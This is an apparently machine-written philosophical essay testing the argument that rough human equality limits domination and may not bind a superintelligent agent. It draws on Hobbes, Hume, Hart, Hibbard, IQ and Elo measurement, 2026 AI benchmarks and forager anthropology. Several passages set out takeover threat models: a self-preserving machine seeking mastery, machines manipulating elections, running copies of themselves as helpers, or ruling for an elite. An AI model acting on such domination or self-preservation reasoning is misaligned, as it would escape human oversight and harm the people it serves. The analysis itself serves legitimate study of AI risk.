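# Rough equality among people as a limit on domination, and whether it would bind a superintelligent agent

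## What is the argument, and who has made it?

People differ in strength, skill and intelligence, but no person is so far ahead of the others that he can dominate them for long without their help. Philosophers have treated this rough equality as one reason why human societies have law and morality, because someone who cannot subdue his neighbours has a reason to come to terms with them. Some writers on artificial intelligence have drawn the worrying conclusion that a machine far more capable than any person would not be subject to whatever restraint rough equality has placed on ambitious people.

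Rough equality is a claim about what one person can do without the help of others, so the history of tyrants does not refute it. Kings and dictators have ruled millions, but they did it through soldiers, officials and taxpayers who cooperated.

Step by step, the argument is this:

1. People are roughly equal in ability.
2. This equality is what has limited domination by individuals.
3. A superintelligent agent would not be roughly equal to anyone.
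4. Such an agent would have a survival drive.
5. No other check would bind it.

Therefore a superintelligent agent could dominate people, and could disrupt ecological and evolutionary processes too.

The list is a reconstruction from the work of Thomas Hobbes, David Hume, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard and later writers on AI. None of their texts contains the whole argument. Any premise could fail while the others hold, so the later sections test them separately.

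The conclusion does not follow without premise 5, which is easy to overlook. Even if equality restrains people, something else might restrain an agent that has no equals. In premise 5, a check is anything that reliably stops or reverses an agent's attempt to dominate others. Governments, rival machines or a large enough crowd of weaker people might each be one.

### Intelligence and power

A superintelligent agent is a system that pursues goals and is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A chess program does not qualify because it beats people at only one thing. A system that answered every question brilliantly but had no goals would not qualify either.

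A survival drive is an agent's tendency to keep itself running, whether as an end in itself or as a means to another goal. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what others call "basic AI drives" are properly described as actions that a system takes while pursuing something else. The dispute is partly about wording, but it is a useful warning against imagining that the system fears death.

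The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term singleton for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its supremacy. The agency could be a democracy, a tyranny or a machine. A superintelligent agent might become a singleton, but intelligence alone would not make it one.

The distinction between intelligence and power causes the most trouble. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals across many kinds of problem by learning, reasoning and planning. Power is the ability to get outcomes even when others resist, whether it comes from muscle, money, office, weapons or loyal friends. "Ability" in premise 1 could mean either. If it means power, the premise is close to what Hobbes and Hart wrote, but a machine's superior intelligence does not by itself show that premise 3 is true. If it means intelligence, premise 3 is true by definition, but it is an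 open question whether equal intelligence ever stopped people from dominating one another. The argument fails if it switches between the two meanings, so it needs the further claim that much greater intelligence brings much greater power.

### Hobbes, Hume and Hart on equality

Hobbes opens the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) entitled *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery* by claiming that people are roughly equal in body and mind. Physically, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in mind, because prudence is only experience, and equal time gives equal experience to all who apply themselves to the same things. He adds that nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and that there is no greater sign of an equal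 distribution, though this is closer to a joke than to evidence. But he excludes science from this comparison. Science, for him, is the skill of reasoning from general rules, which he says very few people have and only in a few things. This exception makes his premise hard to apply to a superintelligent machine, because scientific and technical skill is much of what would set it apart.

Hobbes gave a clearer definition in *Philosophical Elements of a True Citizen*, better known as *De Cive*. He defined equals as those who can do equal things against each other. He argued that all people are equal because even the weakest can kill another person, which is the greatest thing anyone can do to someone else. On this definition, equality is mutual vulnerability and has little to do with talent. A brilliant machine that an ordinary person could permanently shut down would still not be above people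 in Hobbes's sense, while a mediocre machine that nobody could shut down might be.

Hobbes argues that equality leads to rivalry and war, whereas Hart later argued that it leads to restraint. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies, and each knows that the other may come back with allies. It is therefore reasonable for each person to strike first and master as many others as he can, by force or trickery, "till he see no other power great enough to endanger him". Only a common power that keeps everyone in awe ends this condition. So equality by itself restrains nobody in *Leviathan*, but the insecurity it creates gives people a reason to accept a sovereign.

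On Hobbes's account in this passage, any agent with no common power above it has reason to seek mastery over everyone else to preserve itself. People are too evenly matched for any of them to achieve this. A machine with a survival drive and no equals might achieve it, though Hobbes could not have had that case in mind.

In *Of Justice*, a section of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume holds that justice, by which he chiefly means the rules of property and contract, exists only because it is useful. He argues for this by imagining situations in which justice would no longer apply. It would be pointless if nature supplied everything in abundance, or if everyone cared for others as much as for himself. It would no longer bind people in a shipwreck or a famine, or a decent man who has fallen among ruffians.

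Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures who live among people but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could not resist and could never make anyone feel their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but people would not "lie under any restraint of justice" towards them, and the creatures could hold no property against their masters. The two groups would not form a society, which "supposes a degree of equality", because people would only command and the creatures only obey. Human compassion and kindness would be "the only check" on how people treated them.

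Hume's condition is severe because it covers only creatures that can do nothing their masters would mind. He says that animals plainly meet it, and that Europeans were tempted to imagine that the native peoples of America did too, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Europeans' belief in their total superiority was enough to do the damage, and kindness, which should still have restrained them, failed along with justice. Women are his example of a weaker group that doesn't meet the condition. He says that men acting together have the bodily force in every country to keep women in something like slavery, but that women are commonly able to break up the male alliance through social skill and charm. His account of how they do this is dated, but it is still true that a group that would lose every fight may be able to divide the stronger side.

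Hume put humans in the position of the masters, while *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) considers AIs in that position. The paper takes up the "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's thought experiment in which people design a society without knowing what place they will have in it. An AI that reasoned this way might well protect the worst-off humans. It might also see humans roughly as most humans see cows, and leave them out of the contract. The paper notes that people who imagine themselves behind the veil rarely consider that they might turn out to be a cow. This adds a difficulty to Hume's picture, because a principle of fairness protects only those already counted as parties, and an agent with nothing to fear from humans has no prudential reason to count them. The paper raises this only as a possibility, and allows that AIs could also develop moral principles that keep them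 from harming people.

Premises 1 and 2 most closely follow Hart's formulation. In *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he asks what rules any society must have if its members want to survive. He bases his answer on five facts about human beings: they are vulnerable to attack, they are approximately equal, their altruism is limited, their resources are scarce, and their understanding and strength of will are imperfect. He writes that "no individual is so much more powerful than others" that he can dominate them, without co-operation, for more than a short period, since even the strongest must sleep. Hart thinks this approximate equality, more than any other fact, makes obvious the need for a system of mutual forbearance and compromise.

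Hart says in the passage that people differ even more in intellectual capacity than in strength and agility, but he still calls them approximately equal, so by equality he means equality of power. He also says there might have been people who were immensely stronger than the rest and better able to do without sleep, and who would have had much to gain from aggression and little from compromise. A machine that never sleeps comes close to this exception.

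Equality also matters in Hart's account of punishment. Sanctions work because the people who support the law are normally stronger than any likely combination of those who break it. If some individuals were vastly more powerful than others, trying to punish them would fail and would be at least as dangerous as leaving them alone. The weak would then have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their "protection". Hart's example is international affairs, where for centuries great differences in strength between states made organised sanctions impossible and kept law from governing vital issues. But his unequal world has several strong men, each with followers, who are sometimes at war and sometimes in an uneasy peace. Hart did not take the further step to one agent ruling everybody, so premise 5 needs a justification for it.

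Hart offers uncertain support for premise 2. He argues that approximate equality gives people a reason to adopt rules of forbearance, but he leaves it to psychology and sociology to find out what causes societies to have them. Premise 2 is a causal claim about history, so it needs other evidence, such as anthropological findings on coalitions in foraging societies. Hart also insists that the protection need not reach everyone. A society must offer mutual forbearance to enough members to sustain its authority, and those members can then use the law to hold down the rest, as slave-owning societies did despite the rough equality between individuals.

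### Hibbard on the end of rough equality

Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, applied the argument to machines most directly, in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005). He starts from a long-term trend towards equality in the social contract, meaning the laws, morals and conventions by which people live together. His evidence is the end of slavery in most places, the replacement of monarchies by democracies, and the spread of public education and social welfare. He traces the trend to two features of human nature: people have roughly the same intelligence, and they have social emotions, such as sympathy and guilt, together with mental processes specialised for reasoning about obligations and cheating.

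Hibbard uses the chess champion Garry Kasparov to illustrate that people are roughly equal in intelligence. Computers had already matched Kasparov at chess, the skill that set him apart from other people, but they were far from matching the skills he shared with everyone, such as language and movement. Hibbard concludes that differences among humans are "mostly at the margins". The language example is dated, since computers now converse fluently, but his main point was that the human range is narrow compared with what machines could reach.

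Hibbard also explicitly links intelligence to power, which Hart avoided doing. He writes that intelligence is "the ultimate source of power in the world", that humans rule over other species because of it, and that power among humans depends on intelligent inventions such as weapons, organisation and persuasion. He suggests the number of people a mind can know well as a practical measure of intelligence, and puts it at about 200 for a human. A machine that knew everyone, and understood how they all affect one another, could predict and manipulate economies and elections.

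Three years later, Hibbard (2008) widened the argument in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*. He says the social contract rests on three assumptions that people rarely question, namely that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, roughly the same motives, and limited, roughly equal life spans. He argues that intelligent machines and enhanced brains would undo all three. The most intelligent minds would discuss public affairs in terms that ordinary people could not follow, and if their motives resembled human ones, they would shut ordinary people out of important decisions, much as adults now do with children. Hibbard notes that unequal rights have precedents, since the law already gives children, people with severe mental disabilities and animals a different status. Motives could also differ, because a company could build a mind that valued only profit and had none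 of the compassion that partly restrains a human owner. Finally, people expect inheritance taxes to keep family fortunes from growing for ever, but those taxes would not apply to an owner who never died.

One of Hibbard's own examples counts against the idea that intelligence is the ultimate source of power. He observes that even in democracies where intelligence is roughly uniform, some people amass nearly a million times the average person's wealth. He means this as a warning about what happens once money can buy a better brain, but it also shows that wealth, and the power that comes with it, can differ enormously among people of similar intelligence. Equal intelligence can therefore be at most part of what has kept the very rich from ruling outright.

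Hibbard's *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence* (2011) centres on a feedback between money and intelligence. He supposes that people's intelligence comes to depend on how large a brain they can afford, and that their wealth depends on their intelligence. Small initial gaps then become large ones, and the most intelligent would speak languages that others could never learn. The greatest threat, in his view, is superior intelligence working together with corruptible human beings. He expects political support for designs that stop AI from taking control over all humans, but not for efforts to prevent an alliance between AI and the rich and powerful, because politics is likely to favour that alliance.

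Hibbard's main fear differs from the one in the numbered argument, where a single agent acts to preserve itself. As early as 2005, he wrote that machines might come to rule or own the world "for themselves or more likely for a human elite", and he thought the first danger avoidable because people can design the motives of machines. The second danger doesn't require the machine to have a survival drive. It also bears on Hart's condition that nobody can dominate "without co-operation". Rulers have always needed other people to enforce their rule, and those people could refuse. Hibbard warned that intelligent weapons would let a small group rule without the co-operation of citizen soldiers. A machine that removed the need for human enforcers would weaken the limit on domination even if it had no ambitions of its own.

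The ecological part of the conclusion does not come from Hibbard, whose papers of 2005 and 2008 mention the natural environment only in passing. He refers to mining companies that poison the land and people near their mines, and he takes the environmental movement as a model for a campaign to regulate AI. Hume comes closer when he remarks that animals are already in the position of creatures who cannot resist. If he is right, other species never shared in the rough equality among people or gained any standing of their own from it, so any harm to them from a superintelligent agent would have to come about in some way other than the loss of that equality.

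## How unequal are people in ability, and how far above them could a machine stand?

Whether people are roughly equal in ability depends on how one measures ability, and we can't tell from IQ, the best-known measure, because it only ranks people. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) compared IQ with computing power, which is a quantity. He wrote that the highest IQ in history was about 200, "only twice the average", while the largest computer might have 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. He concluded that human minds would differ much more widely once they could move into machines, which may be true even though the comparison is faulty.

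A modern IQ test ranks a person against others of the same age and converts the rank into a number. Test makers set the average at 100 and usually space the scores so that about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. Someone with a score of 130 did better than about 98% of people, but the score doesn't measure how much more he can do. The test makers could just as well have set the average at 500 and kept the same spacing. Hibbard's record holder would then score 600 instead of 200, only 1.2 times the average, although nobody's ability had changed. Early tests did compute a ratio, dividing a child's mental age by his real age and multiplying by 100. A five-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 200 because his mental age was twice his real age, which doesn't mean he was twice as intelligent as the average child.

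RIOT IQ (2025), a company that sells an IQ test, accepts this limit. It says that the ten points between 80 and 90 mark the same difference in intelligence as the ten between 110 and 120, but that someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as smart as someone with 70. Yet equal differences in score may not reflect equal differences in intelligence. Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon, wrote that it did not measure intelligence but gave "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", which he thought good enough for practical purposes.

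Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, explains what Binet probably meant. A metre is the same length whether one adds it to ten metres or to a hundred, so lengths differ only in amount. One can rank prisons by security, but if a higher wall accounts for one step in the ranking and better guards for the next, the steps have no common unit. Michell argues that, as far as anyone knows, psychological attributes are at best ordered in the way prison security is. If he is right, it makes no sense to ask how many times more intelligent a machine is than a human. Premise 3 is unaffected, because it claims only that a machine would greatly outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Performance at a particular task can often be measured in units, such as seconds, errors, problems solved or games won.

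### How much people differ

David Wechsler, the psychologist who later created some of the most widely used IQ tests, tried to measure how far apart the most and least able people are. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), he presented his conclusions as contrary to most opinion at the time. According to a 1936 review of the same title by the psychologist William Stephenson, Wechsler collected about ninety sets of measurements, from groups of about 200 people to nearly 100,000. In each set, he compared the second and the 999th person in every thousand by dividing the higher value by the lower.

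The ratios were small: 1.04 for body temperature, 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.50 for card sorting and 3.81 for a hard learning task. They tended to rise with the complexity of the ability. Wechsler inferred that people differ less than is usually believed. He also gave a ratio of 2.30 for IQ, but that figure has the same fault as Hibbard's.

Stephenson admired the book and agreed that the human range is narrower than people imagine. But he thought Wechsler could have found very different ratios for mental abilities. At University College London, where about 400 students a year took an intelligence test for entry, the second and the 999th in a thousand, counting from the lowest, scored 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. A small ratio may only mean that the test was short. Stephenson pointed out that a longer test would raise the ratio further, because the ablest students would keep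 scoring while the weakest stayed near zero.

Wechsler's cut-off is also a problem for premise 1. The person most likely to dominate everyone else might be one in a million, and a method that stops at the 999th person in a thousand leaves that person out.

People differ far more in what they produce. Wechsler himself thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, and that this slight advantage leads to a vast difference in output. O’Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, studied output in 198 samples, which together covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They asked which of two curves fitted the results better. On a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, most people are near the average and extreme cases are very rare. On a power-law curve most people achieve little and a few achieve an enormous amount. The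 power law fitted better in all 54 academic fields, in all 42 groups of entertainers and in 31 of 42 groups of politicians. The normal curve greatly underestimated the number of stars:

| Group | People | Exceptional result | Number expected on a normal curve | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural researchers | 25,006 | 10 or more papers in leading journals, 2000–2009 | about 35 | 460 |
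| Grammy nominees | 3,313 | more than 10 nominations | 5 | 64 |
| Members of the US House of Representatives | 8,976 | more than 13 terms | at most 13 | 173 |

These figures show that output is very unequal, but they don't establish that it follows a power law. The normal curve was a poor alternative to test it against. The agricultural researchers had published 1.91 papers on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.54, and a normal curve with those values would give more than a fifth of them a negative number of papers. Many other lopsided curves would also have fit the data better than the normal curve. The samples left out people who had no paper, nomination or term.

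mathbabe's *If you redefine “performance,” magical things happen* (2015), a blog post about the study, makes a more basic objection, which is that the result depends on what one chooses to call performance. A Grammy nomination is a scarce prize, and a famous musician has a better chance of another one. A sitting member of Congress has a known name and an office to campaign from. Counts of this kind mix ability with reputation, luck and other people's help.

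The need for other people's help matters most for premise 1. Each of the 173 long-serving Representatives repeatedly needed thousands of voters to agree. The evidence fits Hart's version of rough equality quite well, because he allowed that people differ widely in intellect and denied only that one person could dominate the rest without co-operation. It doesn't support the stronger claim in Hibbard's *The Ethics of Artificial and Augmented Intelligence* that mental ability is spread "quite uniformly" among humans. People do seem close together in basic capacities, but there is no agreed unit for measuring how close.

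### What a large gap looks like in chess

Chess players have a measure that predicts results. In the Elo system, the gap between two players' ratings gives the weaker player's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5 points per game. If the ratings differ by 400 points, the weaker player expects 1/(1 + 10), or about 9% of the points, which he could get from 18 draws and 82 losses in a hundred games. If they differ by 800, he expects 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds against him by ten. The difference between two ratings determines the share of points each player should expect, but the zero point is arbitrary, as with IQ, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400.

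People are very unequal in chess ability. A club player rated 1,600 would expect to score about one point in a thousand games against a champion rated 2,800. But the champion is not superior in general, since the club player may be better at practising law or deceiving people.

Chess programs are now far stronger than the best human players. According to Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?*, as of 2023 the world's strongest player, Magnus Carlsen, had no practical chance of beating the free program Stockfish running on a smartphone, and little chance of a draw. The exact gap is hard to state because programs are usually rated on games against other programs, and people on games against other people. Having no practical chance of winning corresponds roughly to a gap of 800 points or more under the rating formula.

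Hibbard's Kasparov example is partly out of date, because machines now handle language well, which is one of the everyday skills Kasparov shared with other people. But the example still shows that how rare a skill is among people doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is for machines. A machine's victory over a champion is therefore weak evidence of its other abilities.

### Where a larger gap could come from

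Human brains all have much the same design and have to fit inside a skull. Machines don't have these limits, and at least four differences could widen the gap in ability between machines and people.

Speed is the simplest advantage a machine could have over people. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while processors run billions of cycles. But a brain does a huge number of things at once, so a machine wouldn't necessarily think millions of times faster. Even a modest advantage adds up, though. Suppose a program is as good as a competent engineer, works ten times as fast and never stops. A year has 8,760 hours, so the program would do 87,600 hours of human work. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need about 44 years to do the same.

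A machine can also remember much more than a person, and more exactly. People can keep only a few things in mind at once and forget most of what they read, while a program can store whole libraries and search them word for word.

Copying may matter even more, because each new surgeon needs years of training, but a developer who has trained one program can run a thousand copies of it on a thousand sets of hardware. If the work divides neatly, a thousand copies of the engineer program would do nearly 44,000 years of human work in a year. This bears on rough equality because a person who wants to do more than one person's work has to persuade, pay or frighten others into helping, whereas a program that can run copies of itself might supply its own helpers.

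Finally, engineers can add hardware. Hibbard noted in 2001 that Einstein's brain was about 20% larger than average in a region that deals with visualisation and mathematical reasoning, and he asked what artificial brains millions or billions of times larger than ours would mean. One brain is weak evidence that size brings genius, and each addition of hardware may help less than the last. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, tested 15 language models from three families and found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, but that making models larger brought diminishing returns. Models that reason at length before answering were better at mathematics, logic and, more surprisingly, social understanding.

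Speed and copying let a machine do more of what people can already do, but better thinking is a different kind of advantage. A thousand average mathematicians may never find a proof that one great mathematician would. The large human lead over chimpanzees is weaker evidence than people often assume that a machine could think far better than humans. Much of that lead may come from language, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned, rather than from much better individual brains. If so, language may have been a single large gain that machines cannot repeat. But language is a slow and unreliable way to pass on knowledge, and a program that copies everything it has learned into another program would do this far better.

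### How machines compared with people in 2026

No system in 2026 is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The strongest are far ahead of most people at some tasks and behind them at others. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch declared the tier saturated, which means it can no longer distinguish the best systems from one another.

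The same model did worse on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness (the software around the model) that the foundation uses to compare models on equal terms. With another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view, the score was 99.9%. The shortfall therefore depended heavily on the harness, and the lower score alone is poor evidence of a lasting human advantage.

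METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to ordinary work. Its time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best systems have reached that limit. Stephenson's complaint about short tests applies here too, because a test without enough hard questions gives only a lower bound on the ability of whoever did best.

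IQ compares a person with other people, but Zhou and colleagues rate the difficulty of the task itself. They wrote rules for scoring how much a question demands on each of 18 scales, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale starts at zero and has no upper limit. They used a language model to apply the rules to 16,108 test questions, and its ratings agreed well with those of five human judges. A system's ability on a scale depends on how its success rate falls as the demands rise.

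One small model, for example, had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It solved 90.5% of a set of school-level problems that typically demanded about 2 on that scale, but only 13.3% of a set of olympiad problems that demanded 4 or 5. Zhou and colleagues describe these as ratio scales, on which "twice as high" is meaningful. Michell's objection still applies, because the step from level 1 to level 2 may differ in kind from the step from 4 to 5. But the scales do allow a comparison that doesn't depend on who else took the test.

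### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) rejects the idea behind premise 3. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, yet nobody ranks squirrels above humans. Kelly expects machines to think differently from people, with some abilities far beyond ours and others below them. He also thinks that trade-offs rule out a mind that is best at everything. He draws a parallel with industrial machines, which as a class outdo every human physical feat, although no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

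The evidence partly supports him. Zhou and colleagues found that most of their scales for the demands of test questions had only low or moderate correlations with one another, so a question can be hard in one way and easy in another. But two minds can be compared without combining their abilities into a single score. If a machine did better than every human on each of the 18 scales, it would be above humans in a clear sense, however the scales were weighted. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, adds that if "human-level" means at least as good as a human at every mental skill, the first machine to reach that level will probably be much better than humans at many of them.

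Kelly's trade-offs are real for a mind with fixed resources, since an animal that uses more of its brain for memory has less for something else. But a machine can get more hardware, and it can use specialised programs. A general system that can call on Stockfish doesn't need to be good at chess itself. This doesn't prove that one system will ever lead in everything, but premise 3 doesn't require that. A machine could be worse than people at judging wine and still be far above them in every ability that matters for getting its way. Which abilities those are, and whether they would bring it power, are separate questions.

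Kelly also asked why the limit of intelligence should be far above us rather than near our own level. He wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence of AI's abilities growing exponentially. That claim is less convincing now. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that the length of tasks the best systems can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Task length measures performance rather than the money or computing power used, though it is not the same as intelligence, and the trend could stop. Kelly's question about the limit remains open, and chess shows only that the limit in one game was well above the best human.

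### Problems that limit any intelligence

In some tasks extra intelligence makes no difference. Two careful players of noughts and crosses will always draw, so no machine can beat a child who has learned the right moves. Other tasks are too hard for anyone. Weather is chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Instruments a million times more precise would extend it by about 40. Some human behaviour may be unpredictable for the same reason, which would make it harder for a machine to control people by predicting exactly what they will do.

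Limits of this kind rule out omniscience, but they still allow a machine to be far more capable than people. People cope with weather they cannot predict by building roofs and storing food, and a more capable agent could prepare better. It could also make repeated corrections, as a good pinball player does to keep the ball within reach of the flippers. The effect of a single nudge to a chaotic system soon gets lost among other disturbances, so the agent would need to keep observing and adjusting whatever it wanted to steer.

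Kelly's other limit is the need for experiments. He calls it "thinkism" to believe that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Thought alone can't reveal how a cell ages, he argues, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and cells take days, months or years to produce them. In his view, even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. This is a good argument that no machine could master all of science in an afternoon, but a weaker one against a wide gap in ability between machines and people, since human scientists have to wait for the same cells. A better scientist chooses more informative experiments and learns more from each result, and a thousand copies of a machine could run a thousand experiments at once if they had the laboratories.

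## What has stopped single people from dominating human groups?

Hart left it to psychology and sociology to find out why societies restrain aggression. The most useful evidence comes from anthropologists who compare apes with foragers (hunter-gatherers), and it supports only part of premise 2. Many forager groups act together to stop individuals from dominating them, but rough equality alone doesn't make that happen. Chimpanzees, for example, live under their group's strongest male even though a few of them together can overpower him.

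### Alpha males and reverse dominance

An alpha male chimpanzee wins his rank by beating the other males in single combat. He makes them all signal submission frequently, and he has to keep fighting off challengers. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019), the anthropologist Richard Wrangham points out that human leaders, in the societies that have them, depend on allies rather than on being the best fighter. Mobile foragers, who move camp several times a year, have no alpha, because a coalition of the majority stops anyone from controlling the things everyone wants.

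Christopher Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, argues that in egalitarian societies the followers dominate their leaders. In *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, he argues that foragers are as inclined to seek rank as people in chiefdoms or states, and that they look indifferent to it only because subordinates are so firmly in control. If he is right, equality in these groups lasts only as long as people keep enforcing it.

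Earlier anthropologists had mostly explained this equality by the way people got their food. A nomad can own no more than he can carry, for example, so nobody gets rich enough to command others. Boehm objected that many egalitarian peoples grow crops in settled villages or keep herds, so no explanation of this kind covers them all. Egalitarian peoples do share small local groups and a dislike of bossiness. He therefore surveyed published descriptions of 48 small societies around the world, looking for ways people deliberately held their leaders back.

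The mildest sanctions he found were criticism and ridicule. People also disobeyed leaders who gave too many orders. In the most serious cases they removed a leader from his position, drove him out or killed him.

Boehm's examples of killing, reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, come from several continents. In parts of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, Aboriginal people killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura, another Australian people, got rid of a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic by handing him over to a party of Arunta seeking vengeance. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders, and the !Kung of southern Africa sometimes executed extremely aggressive men. Boehm says a whole community can do this readily when the target has no bodyguards or loyal police.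 Killing is harder among peoples who feud, because the dead man's clan will retaliate, though his own clan can kill him without starting a feud.

The survey is good evidence that people in very different places restrain their leaders on purpose. Boehm set aside the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed supposed sorcerers, because their ethnographer doubted that they were consciously picking out aggressive people. But he studied societies that anthropologists already regarded as egalitarian, so we can't infer from his results how common such societies are. We also can't infer from a collection of killings how likely a typical bully was to be killed.

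*Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines four African forager groups that probably have no recent common ancestor. It analyses 666 observations from a database of ethnographic writing and identifies six practices that help keep people equal, including sharing food, deciding by consensus and giving leaders no power to coerce. In the three groups that mostly eat food soon after getting it, people who shared a moral objection to someone's behaviour joined together to suppress it. The fourth group, which puts more work into projects whose benefits come later, used fewer of these methods.

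Moving camp is another of the six practices. People mistreated by a bully can join another group, and if everyone leaves, the bully has nobody to rule. Unlike forming a coalition, leaving takes no strength or planning, but it does require somewhere else to go.

A coalition that prevents one man from ruling can still do a good deal of ruling itself. The equality Boehm describes is chiefly among adult men, and in some forager societies men have the right to give their female relatives in marriage. Wrangham also thinks that once a coalition of men could safely kill the strongest bully, it could kill anyone, and so gained power over the whole group. Hume similarly remarked that men acting together could hold women in something like slavery.

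### Weapons

Apes form coalitions too, so coalitions alone don't explain why humans did away with the alpha. Weapons are one possible explanation. James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza of Tanzania, pointed out that well-armed hunters can easily kill members of their own group. A Hadza man with a grievance can retaliate by stealth, at little risk to himself. Paul Bingham and others have since argued that weapons transformed human social life. Boehm argues that a spear or a thrown club kills from a distance, so a physically weaker man can use it effectively.

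Harvey (2014), in *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics*, gives weapons an even larger role. He argues that coalitions alone can't have produced equality, because a coalition that forms inside a hierarchy will have a hierarchy of its own, and its leader will replace the old alpha. But he thinks that once weapons let any two men kill each other, neither can impose his will on the other, and anyone who wants the group to act has to persuade enough people to join in. Harvey quotes what the Bushmen of southern Africa say when an argument is close to violence: "we are all men and we can fight: I'm going to get my arrows".

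If this is right, the rough equality of power that Hobbes and Hart had in mind is partly a product of technology. A bow makes physical strength matter less, so Hobbes's claim that the weakest can kill the strongest is truer of armed people than of unarmed ones. Equality that depends on tools could disappear when the tools change.

Wrangham doubts the weapons hypothesis mainly because of its timing, and he bases his own dates on skeletal changes. Domesticated animals tend to have shorter faces, smaller teeth and lighter bodies than their wild ancestors, with less difference between males and females. Breeders who selected foxes only for tameness produced several features typical of domestication. *Homo sapiens* went through similar changes, first seen in fossils about 315,000 years old from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. Wrangham infers that from around that time people who were quick to fight left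 fewer descendants. He calls the resulting decline in reactive aggression, meaning impulsive responses to a threat or challenge, self-domestication. Planned violence, which he calls proactive aggression, need not have declined with it.

If a new weapon had caused the change, the weapon should have appeared at about the same time or just before. But people were already making sophisticated spears 400,000 years ago, and the earliest known arrows are only 60,000 to 70,000 years old. Neanderthals apparently also used lethal weapons, yet their skeletons show no signs of self-domestication. Wrangham adds that weapons aren't essential for killing. Lions, wolves and chimpanzees can gang up on an adult of their own species and kill it at little risk, and people can drown a man or throw him off a cliff.

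The objection is serious for anyone who thinks that weapons started self-domestication. It is weaker against the claim that weapons help keep men equal now, which could be true of Hadza hunters whatever happened 300,000 years ago. The objection also depends on reading short faces and small teeth as signs of a milder temper. Wrangham thinks the case for this reading is strong, but he accepts that the features could have evolved separately for reasons unrelated to aggression.

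### Planning in secret

Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, attributes the limit on domination to language, which let people plan killings together. He builds on what he calls Boehm's execution hypothesis, that human morality evolved because groups killed their most antisocial members. In a targeted conspiratorial killing, several people agree in advance on a victim and attack him when he has almost no chance of fighting back.

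Language matters because it lets people plan in secret to kill a bully. A rebel has to find out who else wants the bully dead without letting the bully know. The conspirators then have to agree on a time, a place and a method, and each has to trust that the others will turn up. Chimpanzees can't tell one another whom they want to kill, so one that hates the alpha can only wait for a fight to break out and join in.

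Boehm collected 13 reports of chimpanzee gangs attacking an adult male of their own group and took them as evidence that apes also single out bullies. Wrangham reviewed the same cases and concluded the opposite. The alpha was one of the attackers in six cases and the victim in only three. The gang's leader either became or remained the alpha. In four of the five attacks that observers saw from the start, the victim had walked up to his attackers, so they had not hunted him down.

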